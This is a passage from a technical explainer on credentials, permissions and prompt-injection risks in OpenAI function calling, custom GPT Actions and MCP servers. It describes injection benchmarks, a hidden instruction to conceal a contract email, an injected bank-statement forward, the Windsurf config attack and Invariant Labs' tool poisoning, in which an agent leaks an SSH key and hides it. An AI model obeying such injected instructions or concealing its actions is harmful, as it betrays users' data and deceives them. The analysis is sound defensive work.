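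However, all of this depends on developers doing the work, and the API doesn't check that they have. A developer can give the program a single credential that reaches every customer's data, with no scopes to limit it. Users see a permission prompt only if the developer built one. OpenAI's guide encourages little caution. It says that when the model calls a function, "you must execute it and return the result", and one of its code samples passes the recipient and text of a `send_email` call straight to the function that sends the message. Sample code has to be short, but anyone who copies this sample will have an assistant that sends every email the model writes.

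### Instructions hidden in tool results

The launch post was more cautious, citing a proof-of-concept exploit of the kind Rehberger had demonstrated a month earlier. Willison pointed out that this was prompt injection, a term OpenAI did not use. OpenAI said it was working on the problem, but it left developers to implement the two precautions it advised, which were relying on trusted tools and confirming consequential actions.

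Models have become much harder to mislead since then, but they still aren't reliable. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test, a three-week competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In each scenario, an AI agent was partway through a user's task, and the attacker controlled part of one thing it read. In one, the user asked the agent to check urgent emails, and a fake marketing message contained instructions to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and left no trace of it in its answer.

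Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called tools (4.82%), followed by agents that operated a computer's screen (3.13%) and coding agents (2.51%). Even when the rate per attempt is low, an attacker who keeps trying can succeed. Claude Opus 4.5 had at least one successful attack in 13 of 37 scenarios. However, participants could read the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that a real attacker would usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore warn against treating the rates as a measure of security in real use.

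By fall 2026, recent Gemini models and some Claude models fell for fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from that competition. That figure comes from Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, who then built a stronger, automated attacker at Google DeepMind. It had up to 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios, and its aim was to make the model call a particular tool that had nothing to do with the user's task. The results varied enormously between models:

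| Model | Scenarios in which every attack failed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10% |
| Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% each |

The test conditions were harsh because the researchers had turned off the defenses that Google normally runs around its Gemini models, and because most of the target actions were harmless in themselves, so a model could not rely on recognizing danger. They did not test OpenAI's models. OpenAI itself reported average success rates of 2.94% to 3.77% for indirect attacks on its three GPT-5.6 models, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The attacks and settings differ too much to rank the companies by these numbers.

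Schema typing does not protect against prompt injection. Kurakin and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model called the tool the attacker intended, with every argument present and almost exactly the intended values. A successful injection was therefore a well-formed call that strict mode would have allowed.

The developer's program can still choose which tools to allow based on the conversation so far. For any single request, the API lets it limit the model to some of its tools or rule out tool calls altogether. In an email assistant, the program could withdraw `send_email` as soon as the model has read a message from an unknown sender, and restore it once the user has confirmed a reply. That rule would constantly interrupt a customer service desk, where nearly every message comes from a stranger, so the developer might do better to let the assistant reply only to the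 person who wrote in.

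## GPT Actions in custom GPTs: the builder sets the credentials and marks what needs approval

Custom GPTs, which OpenAI announced in November 2023, are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose, with their own instructions and reference files. OpenAI promised that anyone could build one without writing code. At launch, builders and users both needed a ChatGPT Plus subscription (Willison, 2023, *Exploring GPTs*). *Actions* gave a GPT access to outside services. They used the same kind of OpenAPI file as plugins, but the builder now decided how each call would authenticate and which calls needed the user's approval every time.

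### Pasting in an API

To add an action, the builder pastes an OpenAPI schema into the GPT editor, imports one from a web address or starts from a built-in example. The editor then lists the actions it finds or reports errors in the schema. A developer explained in the forum thread *How to Migrate from ChatGPT Plugins to Actions* that the rest of a plugin's manifest, including its authentication, became settings in the editor.

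A plugin's developer normally ran the service behind it. A GPT's builder can attach an API that belongs to someone else, so the user may be dealing with a builder and an API operator who have never been in contact. Some builders seem not to have known what they were attaching. In *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*, Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2024) found that 1.93% of GPTs with actions included OpenAI Profile, a sample action from the editor that connected to OpenAI's own models, which a GPT can already use. A few builders had left in the editor's sample action for a pet store.

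Schema typing changed little between plugins and GPT Actions. OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* limits an endpoint's description to 300 characters and a parameter's to 700, whereas a plugin's description could have 8,000. OpenAI also asks builders not to write descriptions that push the GPT to use an action unprompted, and recommends that APIs return raw data instead of prose. But the builder writes the GPT's general instructions too, and these apply to every conversation, so the short limits do little to restrain a builder who wants to steer the model.

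### Three authentication choices

OpenAI's *GPT Action authentication* describes three settings, with "None" as the default.

| Setting | Whose authority the call carries | Who holds the secret | What a user of someone else's GPT can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody's, since the API accepts calls from anyone | There is no secret | There is no sign-in step |
| API key | The key owner's, usually the builder's, whoever is chatting | The builder, and OpenAI in encrypted form | There is no sign-in step, so it looks the same as "None" |
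| OAuth | The user's, within the scopes the builder requested | The builder and OpenAI hold the client secret; ChatGPT holds the user's token | The domain on the sign-in button, the client ID, and whatever the provider's approval page shows |

OpenAI suggests the "None" authentication setting for a user's first contact with a service, because some people leave when they have to sign in. A builder can combine it with one of the other settings, so that some endpoints are open and the rest need a credential.

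An API key identifies the GPT to the service, but not the person using it. A key is fine for a weather service that bills the builder for each request, but it would be a serious mistake for a mailbox. If a builder connected their own mailbox with a key and shared the GPT by link, anyone with the link could ask it to read the builder's mail. The GPT would be a confused deputy, using the builder's authority on behalf of strangers. An instruction such as "only discuss newsletters" would not reliably prevent this, because the model might not follow it.

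With OAuth, each user acts under their own account. The first time a user's message calls for the action, ChatGPT shows a "Sign in to [domain]" button. After the user signs in, ChatGPT attaches their token to every request, so the builder receives the token only if they also run the API.

OpenAI's rules for actions fixed at least one weakness of plugin sign-in by requiring the `state` value, which had been guessable when users installed plugins. Each GPT has its own callback address, which contains the GPT's identifier. Builders with several GPTs have to register each address with the provider or use a wildcard, a pattern that matches many addresses. OpenAI says the choice depends on "risk tolerance". A wildcard that matched any GPT's identifier would also match an attacker's GPT, which could reopen the return-address flaw that Carmel reported in plugins.

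The provider still enforced the scopes, but the builder chose which ones to request. A user who thought the request excessive could often only refuse it and do without the action. For actions that used an API key, users had no say over scopes.

### Tying the sign-in to the API's domain

OAuth can expose a user's account if the builder can pair one service's sign-in page with an unrelated server. Suppose a builder registers an app with a legitimate mail provider, enters that provider's sign-in page in the editor, and points the action at their own server. The user signs in on the real page and sees nothing wrong. ChatGPT receives a valid token and sends it with the first request to the builder's server, which can then use it to read the mailbox directly.

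OpenAI blocks this by requiring every domain in the OAuth exchange to match the domain of the action's main endpoints, so the token goes back to the company that issued it. The rule doesn't depend on what the model outputs, so an injected instruction can't bypass it.

OpenAI's rule that the sign-in domain must match the API's domain has exceptions for Google, Microsoft and Adobe, probably because these companies sign users in on one domain and offer their APIs on others. The exception's wording does not require the API endpoint to belong to the same company as the sign-in domain. A builder could therefore combine a Google sign-in with an endpoint outside Google, and the user would depend on Google's checks on the builder's app. Google and Microsoft also run many of the mailboxes that people would most want to connect.

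The domain rule also doesn't cover access that a service has obtained separately. An action built like the plugin AskTheCode, which kept its users' GitHub credentials itself, would satisfy the rule because ChatGPT would connect only to the intermediary's domain.

### Marking an action as consequential

For plugins, developers had to build any confirmation step themselves. With actions, ChatGPT asks for approval, and a field in the schema called `x-openai-isConsequential` determines how often:

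- If the field is `true`, ChatGPT asks before every call and does not offer an "always allow" button. OpenAI gives booking and paying for a hotel room as an example.
- If it is `false`, ChatGPT shows the "always allow" button.
- If the builder leaves it out, ChatGPT treats GET requests as `false` and all others as `true`.

The defaults use the request method to distinguish reading from writing, since web services conventionally use GET to retrieve something and POST to create or change it. But some services use POST for complicated searches, and by default ChatGPT asks the user to approve each one. Others may change data in response to a GET request, and ChatGPT then offers "always allow" for a write action.

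Suppose a builder makes a GPT for email, with OAuth and permission to read and send. The relevant part of the schema could look like this:

```yaml
paths:
  /messages:
    get:
      operationId: read_email
    post:
      operationId: send_email
      x-openai-isConsequential: false
```

Without the last line, ChatGPT would ask for approval before sending each email. The builder, who tests the GPT all day, adds the line because the repeated requests are tiresome. A user then asks the GPT to reply to Anya. ChatGPT asks for approval, and the user, who expects to send many replies, clicks "always allow", as they already did for `read_email`.

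Later the user asks for a summary of new mail. One message contains a stranger's instruction to forward a bank statement. If the model follows it, ChatGPT runs the call to `send_email` without asking the user for approval. With the default setting, ChatGPT would have asked the user to approve sending an email when they had only asked for a summary.

Only the stranger in this example meant any harm. Builders had an ordinary reason to want fewer prompts, and the forum page *GPT action not call my APIs sometimes* lists a thread from March 2025 on how to disable the confirmation. A dishonest builder who runs the API wouldn't need the flag, because their server could send mail in response to a GET request.

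Even so, permission prompts improved more than any of the other three controls. Rehberger's web page could make ChatGPT skip asking the user for permission, but the approval button is part of ChatGPT's software, so an injected instruction should not be able to remove it. The builder can let users dismiss the prompt permanently, but cannot use the flag to remove it from the start.

### Privacy policies and approved domains

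OpenAI requires a valid privacy policy URL for public GPTs with actions, including those shared by link. Each policy covers an action rather than the whole GPT, so someone who uses a GPT with three actions from different companies would have to find and read three policies.

OpenAI also tells users that builders cannot see their conversations. The GPT itself does not give builders access, but ChatGPT may send parts of a conversation to an action's endpoint, which the builder may own. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* states that the company does not audit or control what outside services do with the data, and advises people to use only GPTs whose services they trust.

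Organisations have a firmer control. OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* explains that a workspace owner can restrict actions to a list of approved domains, and that an empty list blocks all actions. The restriction applies before an action sends any data, whatever the builder or the model does. Approving a domain also approves its subdomains, so an owner who approved a hosting company's shared domain could admit services from many of its customers.

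The list applies only to GPTs created in the workspace. A separate setting lets administrators allow all outside GPTs, only those an owner has approved, or none. If an organisation restricts its own builders but allows every outside GPT, its members can get around the list by using outside GPTs. People with personal accounts have no such list and must judge each GPT themselves.

### What actions collected

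In May 2024, Wu and colleagues gathered about 119,000 GPTs, mostly through unofficial directories, because OpenAI offered no way to download them in bulk. Only 4.6% of the GPTs had actions, of which 4,592 were distinct. The researchers used a language model to sort the actions' input descriptions into 145 types of data. Their counts cover what actions were set up to request and give an unused GPT the same weight as a popular one, because they did not measure traffic.

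Nearly half of the actions requested at least five types of data, and a fifth requested ten or more. The most common type was the search query, which 46.5% of GPTs with actions collected in raw or processed form. In a GPT called Healthy Chef, an action from the recipe service Spoonacular received the user's ingredients and dietary preferences. Another action, from the advertising service Adzedek, received the entire request, including health details that neither recipes nor advertisements required. A free-text field for the whole query can send far more data than a list of ingredients, even if both calls are correctly typed.

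OpenAI prohibited actions from collecting passwords, API keys and similar credentials. Among GPTs with actions, 9.1% collected them anyway, with 6.1% requesting API keys, 2.2% access tokens and 0.7% passwords. One GPT that requested passwords, the task manager Cax TaskPal, responded to the researchers that it needed a username and password for OAuth, although OAuth is designed to let users grant access without sharing their password.

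The researchers classed 82.9% of the actions as third-party because the action's domain did not match the GPT's. This is a rough test, since a builder who ran their own API on a hosting company's domain could be counted as a third party. The interface did not show users which actions a GPT contained. About 9% of GPTs with actions had more than one, and all of a GPT's actions shared the same conversation, as plugins had. AdIntelli, another advertising service, appeared in 3.5% of GPTs with actions and could have tracked users from one GPT to another.

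The privacy policies were often uninformative. Wu and colleagues could retrieve them for 94% of actions, but more than a third were duplicates of another action's policy. Among the most frequently duplicated policies, 27% were empty and 5.3% were OpenAI's own policy. For most types of data, most policies did not mention the collection. Nearly half of the actions had a policy that covered more than half of the data they collected, but only 5.8% had one that covered all of it. The paper's abstract calls these 5.8% clear disclosures, but the detailed results also count vague ones, such as a general reference to "user data".

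The researchers checked their method by hand on 113 actions and found it 87% accurate. When the method reported a missing or contradictory disclosure, it was wrong about 13% of the time, but it overlooked very few real ones. Disclosure was therefore probably somewhat better than the figures suggest, though not by enough to make the policies a good basis for trust.

Server trust became weaker than for plugins, which OpenAI had at least reviewed superficially. OpenAI announced systems to check GPTs against its usage policies, let builders verify their identity, and gave users a way to report problems. Verification identifies the builder, who may not run the API, and builders can share a GPT by link without listing it in the store. According to Wu and colleagues, OpenAI also stated that it might not review GPTs at all.

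### Retirement in December 2026

OpenAI is now withdrawing custom GPTs in favor of its 2026 plugins. By August 2026, people with personal accounts could no longer create GPTs, as OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs* explains. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* announced the full retirement on September 11. In early December 2026, the position is as follows:

| Account | Can it create new GPTs? | When do existing GPTs stop working? |
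|---|---|---|
| Free, Go, Plus and Pro | No | December 11, 2026 |
| Business | Depends on availability and workspace settings | See the notice to the workspace |
| Edu | Depends on availability and workspace settings | See the notice to the workspace |
| Enterprise | Not since October 26, 2026 | December 11, 2026, or February 11, 2027 with an approved deferral |
| Enterprise under FedRAMP, the US government's security program for cloud services | Yes | February 11, 2027 |

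The date for personal accounts comes from a notice to users that enlinea.pe's *ChatGPT* (2026) reported in November. According to OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*, a public GPT built in an affected Enterprise workspace follows the Enterprise schedule, even for people who open it from a personal account.

Builders with access to the migration tool can turn a GPT into a plugin. The tool can transfer the GPT's instructions and reference files. The original GPT then becomes read-only until it is retired. People who could use the GPT do not automatically get access to the plugin, so builders have to share it themselves.

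Custom actions do not transfer automatically. OpenAI tells builders to set up and test a replacement before relying on the plugin. Info Data's *OpenAI manda in pensione i GPT personalizzati* (2026) reported that this will often mean rebuilding the action with a supported connector or an MCP server. A builder who had pasted in a schema and a key may need to find or run a server that uses a different protocol, and decide again whose credentials it should use.

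## Local MCP servers: programs on the user's machine, and where their credentials are kept

A GPT action works only in ChatGPT, so a developer who also wanted to connect the mailbox to Claude or a code editor had to build a separate integration for each. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 to end this duplication. With a shared standard, ten clients and ten servers can replace the hundred separate integrations that ten applications and ten services could otherwise need.

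In MCP, the *host* is the AI application, such as Claude Desktop; the *client* is the part of the host that communicates over MCP; and the *server* is the program that offers tools. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created the protocol at Anthropic. Anthropic published it with software development kits (SDKs), which are libraries for building clients and servers, and with ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and a few other systems.

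At first Claude could connect only to *local servers*, which run on the user's computer. Willison (2024) noted on launch day that the specification already described connections to remote servers over HTTP. Local servers were easy to try because they needed no hosting, and they could work with files on the machine. But unlike plugins, they ran other people's code on the same computer as the user's documents and saved passwords.

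### From a configuration entry to a running program

Claude Desktop keeps its list of local servers in a text file called `claude_desktop_config.json`. An entry for the email example might look like this:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "example-mail": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "example-mail-server"],
      "env": { "MAIL_API_KEY": "(key from the mail provider)" }
    }
  }
}
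```

Together, `command` and `args` are what a person would type in a terminal to start the program. `npx` runs JavaScript packages, downloading them if necessary, and `-y` agrees to the installation in advance. The `env` block sets environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. The Model Context Protocol project's setup guide has an entry of the same form for the Brave search engine, with the API key in the same place.

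1. The user saves the file and restarts Claude Desktop.
2. Claude Desktop runs the command. The mail server starts as a subprocess, meaning a program that another program has launched and can stop.
3. The client asks the server for its tools and receives the definitions of `read_email` and `send_email`.
4. When the model emits a tool call, the client writes it to the server's *standard input*, a text channel that every program has from the start.
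5. The server contacts the mail provider, using the API key, and writes the result to its *standard output*.

This way of communicating is called stdio. A reply to Anya would reach the server as a single line of text, shown here without its metadata:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call", "params": {"name": "send_email", "arguments": {"to": "anya@example.com", "body": "Friday works for me."}}}
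```

The current rules, in Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), allow only such messages on the two channels. To shut a server down, the client closes the server's input, waits for it to exit and forces it to stop if it doesn't. If the server crashes, the client should restart it.

The mail API key is in a plain-text configuration file that another tool may be able to read. For example, the user may also have installed a server for working with files and given it access to the whole home folder. An instruction hidden in a document could then lead the model to open the configuration file, which would put the key into the conversation.

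### What the program can reach

The project's own Filesystem Server takes a list of allowed folders in its `args`, such as the desktop and the downloads folder. But according to the setup guide, it runs with the permissions of the user's account and can do any file operation the user could do by hand. The server's own code enforces the list by checking each path against it. The operating system would let the server open any of the user's other files, so a server with a bug or a dishonest author could give access to files outside those folders.

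The mail server has the same access. It needs only a network connection and one key, but it could also read the user's tax returns or the keys in other configuration entries, and send them anywhere. It can do this without a tool call, because its code is running before the user types anything.

Libraries differ in which of the host's other environment variables they pass to a server. By default, ExMCP, a third-party library, passes a small list plus any the developer adds. It can also pass all of them to servers the developer explicitly trusts. The default keeps some unrelated secrets out of the server's environment, but the server could still open the files where people usually store them.

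### Why a local server doesn't use MCP's OAuth rules

Claude Desktop sends an email over two connections, one from the client to the MCP server and one from the server to the mail provider.

Over stdio, the first connection needs no sign-in. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) compares it to piping a request to `curl`, a command-line program that doesn't authenticate its caller. The client starts the server and controls both ends of the connection, so strangers on the internet can't send it messages. MCP's OAuth rules are meant for servers reached over HTTP, where anyone might connect. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, stdio servers "SHOULD NOT" follow those rules and should take credentials from the environment instead. The March 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) already included the same sentence.

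OAuth would still be useful for the second connection, which gives access to the user's mail. The rule does not prevent the server from running its own OAuth exchange with the mail provider, and the Model Context Protocol project's authorization tutorial also allows credentials from a library built into the server. OAuth would let the user approve scopes and revoke this one program's access, but it is much more work for the developer than reading a key from a variable, which takes one line of code. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) points out that not all services support OAuth, so many MCP tools have to ask for an API key.

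A pasted key usually works until someone deletes it, and its permissions depend on what the provider offered when the user created it. If the provider offers only full-access keys, a server meant for reading mail can also send it.

### Storing the key

| Method | Where the key is | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration file | In plain text in the host's settings | Very little, since any program running as the user can read the file |
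| Environment variable set elsewhere | Often in a `.env` file or startup script, also in plain text | Leaks when someone shares or publishes the configuration file |
| Operating system's keychain | In encrypted storage | Theft of the key from a copied file or backup |
| Desktop extension | In the keychain, if the developer marked the field as sensitive | The same, without the user having to set it up |

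An environment variable delivers a key to a program, but the key must first be stored somewhere. In the email entry above, the configuration file stores it. The security company Astrix has released a wrapper that instead fetches the key from an online vault and starts the server with the key in its environment, so the server needs no changes.

Desktop extensions are packages that install a local server in Claude Desktop with one click. They replace the JSON file with a settings form. According to Anthropic's *Getting Started with Local MCP Servers on Claude Desktop* (2026), Claude Desktop encrypts any value the developer has marked `"sensitive": true`, using Keychain on macOS or Credential Manager on Windows. If the developer forgets to mark a field, its value doesn't get this protection.

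All four methods still give the mail server the key, which it needs to work. Encrypted storage helps protect the key if a backup is stolen or another program tries to read it, but not if the server itself is malicious, because the server receives the key on startup.

### The Astrix survey

In *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, Skverer (2025) tried to measure how published servers handle credentials. Skverer works at Astrix, which sells software for managing the credentials of AI agents and other programs.

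GitHub's search interface returns at most 1,000 results per query. The Astrix team therefore combined many narrow queries, by programming language and by telltale strings such as the name of Claude Desktop's configuration file, and sorted the results by stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. They found 5,205 repositories. They then used a language model to read each repository's README, the file that introduces a project, and record whether it described a real server and which credentials the server used.

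| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Servers that need credentials | 88% |
| Servers that use static API keys or personal access tokens | 53% |
| Servers that use OAuth | 8.5% |
| Servers with credentials of unknown type | 26.4% |
| API keys passed through plain environment variables | 79% |

The percentages for the three credential types add up to about 88%, so they seem to be shares of all the servers. Among servers whose credential type is known, static credentials outnumber OAuth by about six to one.

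Skverer refers to over 5,200 servers but also reports that about 30% of the downloaded repositories didn't contain a real one, so the percentages probably describe around 3,700. The language model also had trouble with some of the questions. Skverer considers the 88% figure likely to be inaccurate, because a README can mention credentials that the server doesn't require. The team also gave up on separating sensitive tools from harmless ones. Searching for Claude Desktop's configuration file probably favored local servers, for which OAuth is less common. The survey covered published code, so it gave abandoned projects the same weight as those in daily use.

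The 79% mostly reflects developers doing what the specification recommends. The 53% is more worrying, because those keys last a long time and people rarely replace them. Skverer traces the habit to Anthropic's first sample servers, which used personal access tokens for GitHub and GitLab and a username and password for the Postgres database. The launch specification didn't cover where credentials should go. The project later corrected the samples, but by then thousands of developers had copied the pattern. Astrix's wrapper addresses only part of this because, as Skverer acknowledges, a key in a vault can still grant too much access and last too long.

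### The dispute over launching commands

In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called the way MCP's official SDKs start local servers a "critical, systemic vulnerability". OX sells security software. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, its investigation began with a single product, the research assistant GPT Researcher, which let users configure their own stdio server.

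The behavior itself isn't in doubt. A program that uses an SDK passes it a command and arguments, and the SDK runs them. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the SDK returns an error, but by then the command has run, as OX Security demonstrated. On a user's own computer this gives nobody new powers, since anyone who can edit the configuration file can usually run commands anyway. It becomes dangerous when the command comes from someone else. OX found several ways this could happen:

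- **Letta AI**, a platform for building agents, offered only HTTP connections in its interface. Its production servers also accepted a stdio entry if a logged-in customer altered the request, so the customer could run commands on the company's machines.
- **LangFlow**, an open-source tool owned by IBM, gave a session token to anyone who asked, and with it the ability to add stdio servers. OX counted over 915 copies reachable from the internet.
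- **Flowise** knew of the risk and allowed only certain commands. One of them was `npx`, which can itself run other commands, so the restriction failed.
- **Windsurf**, a code editor with an AI agent, let the agent change the file that lists its MCP servers. An instruction hidden in a web page led it to add an entry, which ran at once. OX calls this a zero-click attack, although the user first had to copy a prompt from the attacker's site.

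OX ran commands on six live platforms. Its page lists ten vulnerability reports, three of which have patches. These findings are strong evidence about the named products, but the larger numbers, 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances, measure how widely people use the software. Many of those installations probably launch only commands that their own developers wrote, and OX didn't show that a stranger could change those commands.

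OX asked Anthropic to change the SDKs, and Anthropic declined. OX says Anthropic considers the launch mechanism a secure default and holds developers responsible for checking input. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* attributes this account to OX and notes that Anthropic's only word on the record is "expected".

Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* excludes a malicious local server from the threats the SDK defends against, because it "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". The intended safeguard is the user's permission before the server runs. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires any application that offers one-click installation of local servers to show the full command, warn that it runs code on the user's system and wait for approval.

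That reasoning works for Claude Desktop, where the person who approves the command owns the computer, but not for Letta or LangFlow, where the person entering the command may be attacking someone else's computer. The SDK is the same in both cases. People disagree about whether its developers should have anticipated web services that pass a visitor's text straight to it, or whether the services are entirely at fault.

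OX proposed four changes, which flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post highly critical of Anthropic, lists:

1. Launch servers only from a manifest, instead of from free-form commands.
2. Block high-risk programs by default.
3. Require developers to switch on a "dangerous mode" before they can use arguments that vary.
4. Have marketplaces demand signed manifests from verified developers.

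OX's claim that a fix in the SDKs would have protected every project at once seems too optimistic. Its own successful attack on Flowise shows that a list of permitted commands gives little protection when it has to include `npx`. The SDK also receives finished text with no indication of whether a developer or a visitor wrote it, so the "dangerous mode" would have to cover every launch or rely on developers to recognize the risky ones. A manifest would stop a visitor from typing in a command, but the package named in the manifest would still run with full access.

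Still, when many unrelated teams make the same mistake with the same function, the function is probably too easy to misuse. Requiring developers to set a switch for each stdio launch would have been a nuisance, but it would have made the teams behind Letta and LangFlow consider who was supplying the command. The direct fault is in their products, but Anthropic could have made it less likely with little effort.

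### Sandboxes for local servers in 2026

The project's guidance recommends but doesn't require ("SHOULD") running local servers in a sandbox, where the operating system limits what they can reach. The SDKs don't include a sandbox.

The code editor VS Code added sandboxes for local MCP servers in version 1.112, on March 18, 2026, according to awesome-ai-radar's *VS Code 1.112 Ships MCP Server Sandboxing and Expanded Agent Autonomy*. VS Code's *MCP configuration reference* explains that users turn the feature on for each server and can then deny access to files, choose where the server may write, and list the internet domains it may contact. Sandboxing works on macOS and Linux but not Windows.

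Anthropic has released its own sandbox program, which can wrap an MCP server or any other process, as an open-source research preview. It restricts both files and network connections, because a program with free network access can send out any files it can read, and one with free access to files could escape the sandbox and regain the network. By the end of May 2026, Willison (2026) considered the program mature enough for a serious trial. Docker, which packages software into isolated containers, can also run local servers that come as container images, according to Docker's *MCP gateway*.

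For the mail server, a good sandbox would block access to the user's documents and allow connections only to the mail provider. A malicious server could not then read tax returns or send the API key to its author's website. It could still misuse the mailbox, for example by emailing copies of messages to its author, since that traffic goes to the permitted domain. The sandbox also would not stop the model from forwarding a bank statement on a stranger's instruction, because it cannot distinguish this from any other email.

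Sandboxes remain optional in these tools, and the desktop extensions described in Anthropic's *Desktop extensions* run with the user's permissions. For most people, this gives an extension access to nearly everything of value on the computer, although Anthropic's page presents the limit to "only what the user can access" as a reassurance.

### How the controls fared on the user's machine

MCP tools have typed inputs, much like functions, but those types apply only to tool calls, and a local server can act without a tool call. The command that starts the server is also typed: the security firm Cantina shows that in the official Python SDK, `command` is a string and `args` is a list of strings. Every command that OX ran matched those types.

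Authentication scopes became weaker than with GPT Actions. When an action used OAuth, the user had to go through the provider's approval page, but a local server with a pasted key skips that page. Users can still create a read-only key if the provider offers one.

Safety now depends mostly on whether the server can be trusted. Unlike with plugins, users can often read a local server's source code and keep a version they have checked. Few people will do so, however, and the entry for the mail server doesn't specify a version. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* reports that the directory MCP.so grew from 714 servers in January 2025 to 16,098 that July. When OX submitted a test server with malicious behavior to 11 directories, nine accepted it.

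Anthropic reviews the extensions in its directory, and companies on its Team and Enterprise plans can limit employees to an approved list. Extensions from the directory update automatically by default, so users get security fixes quickly, but they would get a harmful change just as quickly if the review missed it. A server can turn malicious, as the email package postmark-mcp did in September 2025.

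Claude Desktop asks for permission before each file operation, and VS Code asks before MCP tool calls by default, according to VS Code's *Extending agents with MCP servers*. But these prompts appear only when the model requests a tool call. The user's only chance to stop a malicious local server is before it first starts, and someone who pastes an entry from a README into the configuration file may see no prompt then.

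## Tool descriptions in MCP: text from the server that the model treats as guidance

A sandbox can stop a malicious server from reading the user's files, but the server still supplies text to the model. Each MCP server defines its own tools, and the client puts these definitions in the model's context, usually word for word. A definition can influence the model even if it never calls the tool. For example, the ChatGPT plugin AMZPRO changed the language of unrelated answers.

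### Definitions that arrive while the application is running

The client requests definitions with a message called `tools/list`. The mail server's reply might include this entry:

```json
{
  "name": "read_email",
  "description": "Find and read messages in the user's mailbox.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "from": { "type": "string" } }
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true, "openWorldHint": true }
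}
```

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the July 2026 specification, allows a server's list of tools to change. A server that supports notifications should announce a change, and the client can then send `tools/list` again. Each reply includes a time limit for reusing it, five minutes in the specification's example. This flexibility lets a mail service, for example, add a tool for calendar invitations without waiting for every application to update, and offer `send_email` only to users whose token includes permission to send.

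With function calling, the developer writes the tool definitions into the program, and they change only when the developer edits them. In MCP, whoever runs the server controls the definitions. If a user approves a remote mail server on Monday, its operator can change the description of `send_email` on Tuesday without touching the user's computer. For a local server, a new description usually comes with a new release of the program, which `npx` may download automatically if the configuration entry doesn't specify a version.

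According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, the tool list no longer varies between connections, though it may still depend on the user's authorization. A dishonest server could ignore this rule and show a reviewer a harmless definition while showing everyone else a different one.

### Typing rules, 2024 to 2026

MCP tools have had input schemas since the protocol's first version in November 2024. The June 2025 revision added output schemas, which describe the form of a tool's structured results. A server that declares an output schema must return results that conform to it, and clients should check them. An output schema for `read_email` could require a sender, a date and a body for every message.

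Until July 2026, the top level of an input schema could hold only `type`, `properties` and `required`. Model Context Protocol's November 2025 revision had made 2020-12 the default version of JSON Schema, and the July revision allowed all of that version's keywords. A tool can now require, for example, either a message ID or a sender's name. The Model Context Protocol proposal for the change also describes two new risks. A schema can refer to another schema at a web address, which a malicious server could use to make a client without safeguards fetch pages inside a company's network. Clients therefore must not follow such references by default. Very complicated schemas could also use too much of the client's processor time, so clients should set limits.

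### Behavior hints

The March 2025 revision introduced *annotations*, with which a server describes how a tool behaves. Apart from a display title, there are four:

| Annotation | What it claims when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not only add to it | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | false |
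| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside people or systems, so its results may contain untrusted text | true |

When a tool has no annotations, the default values are the riskiest ones. A client can use the annotations to decide when to ask the user for approval, for example by running read-only tools without asking.

A dishonest server could mark `send_email` as read-only so that the client skips the prompt. The specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers altogether. The compromise was to call all annotations hints and let each client decide how much weight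 to give them.

The protocol doesn't define what makes a server trusted. According to the same post, most clients trust any server the user has installed. The requirement then achieves very little, because a server can send annotations only after the user has installed or connected it.

Even accurate annotations describe only one tool at a time, but tools can be dangerous in combination, as Rehberger's demonstration showed. By March 2026, five proposals for new annotations or related features were open, and some would help clients detect such combinations. A client could, for instance, require more approvals once the model has read text from strangers.

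### Invariant Labs' demonstrations of April 2025

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) coined the term *tool poisoning* for attacks that hide instructions in a tool's description. The company, which develops security tools for AI agents, tried two such attacks on Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent, and described a third.

In the first, a malicious server offered a tool for adding two numbers, with an extra text parameter for a side note. The tool's description told the agent to read Cursor's MCP configuration file and the user's SSH key (a private key for logging in to other computers), put their contents into the side note, and not mention it. When the user asked for a sum, the agent read the files, sent their contents to the server in the tool call, and replied about arithmetic. Cursor asked for approval before the call, but its dialog showed a simplified tool name, and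 even the expanded view left out part of the input, including the key.

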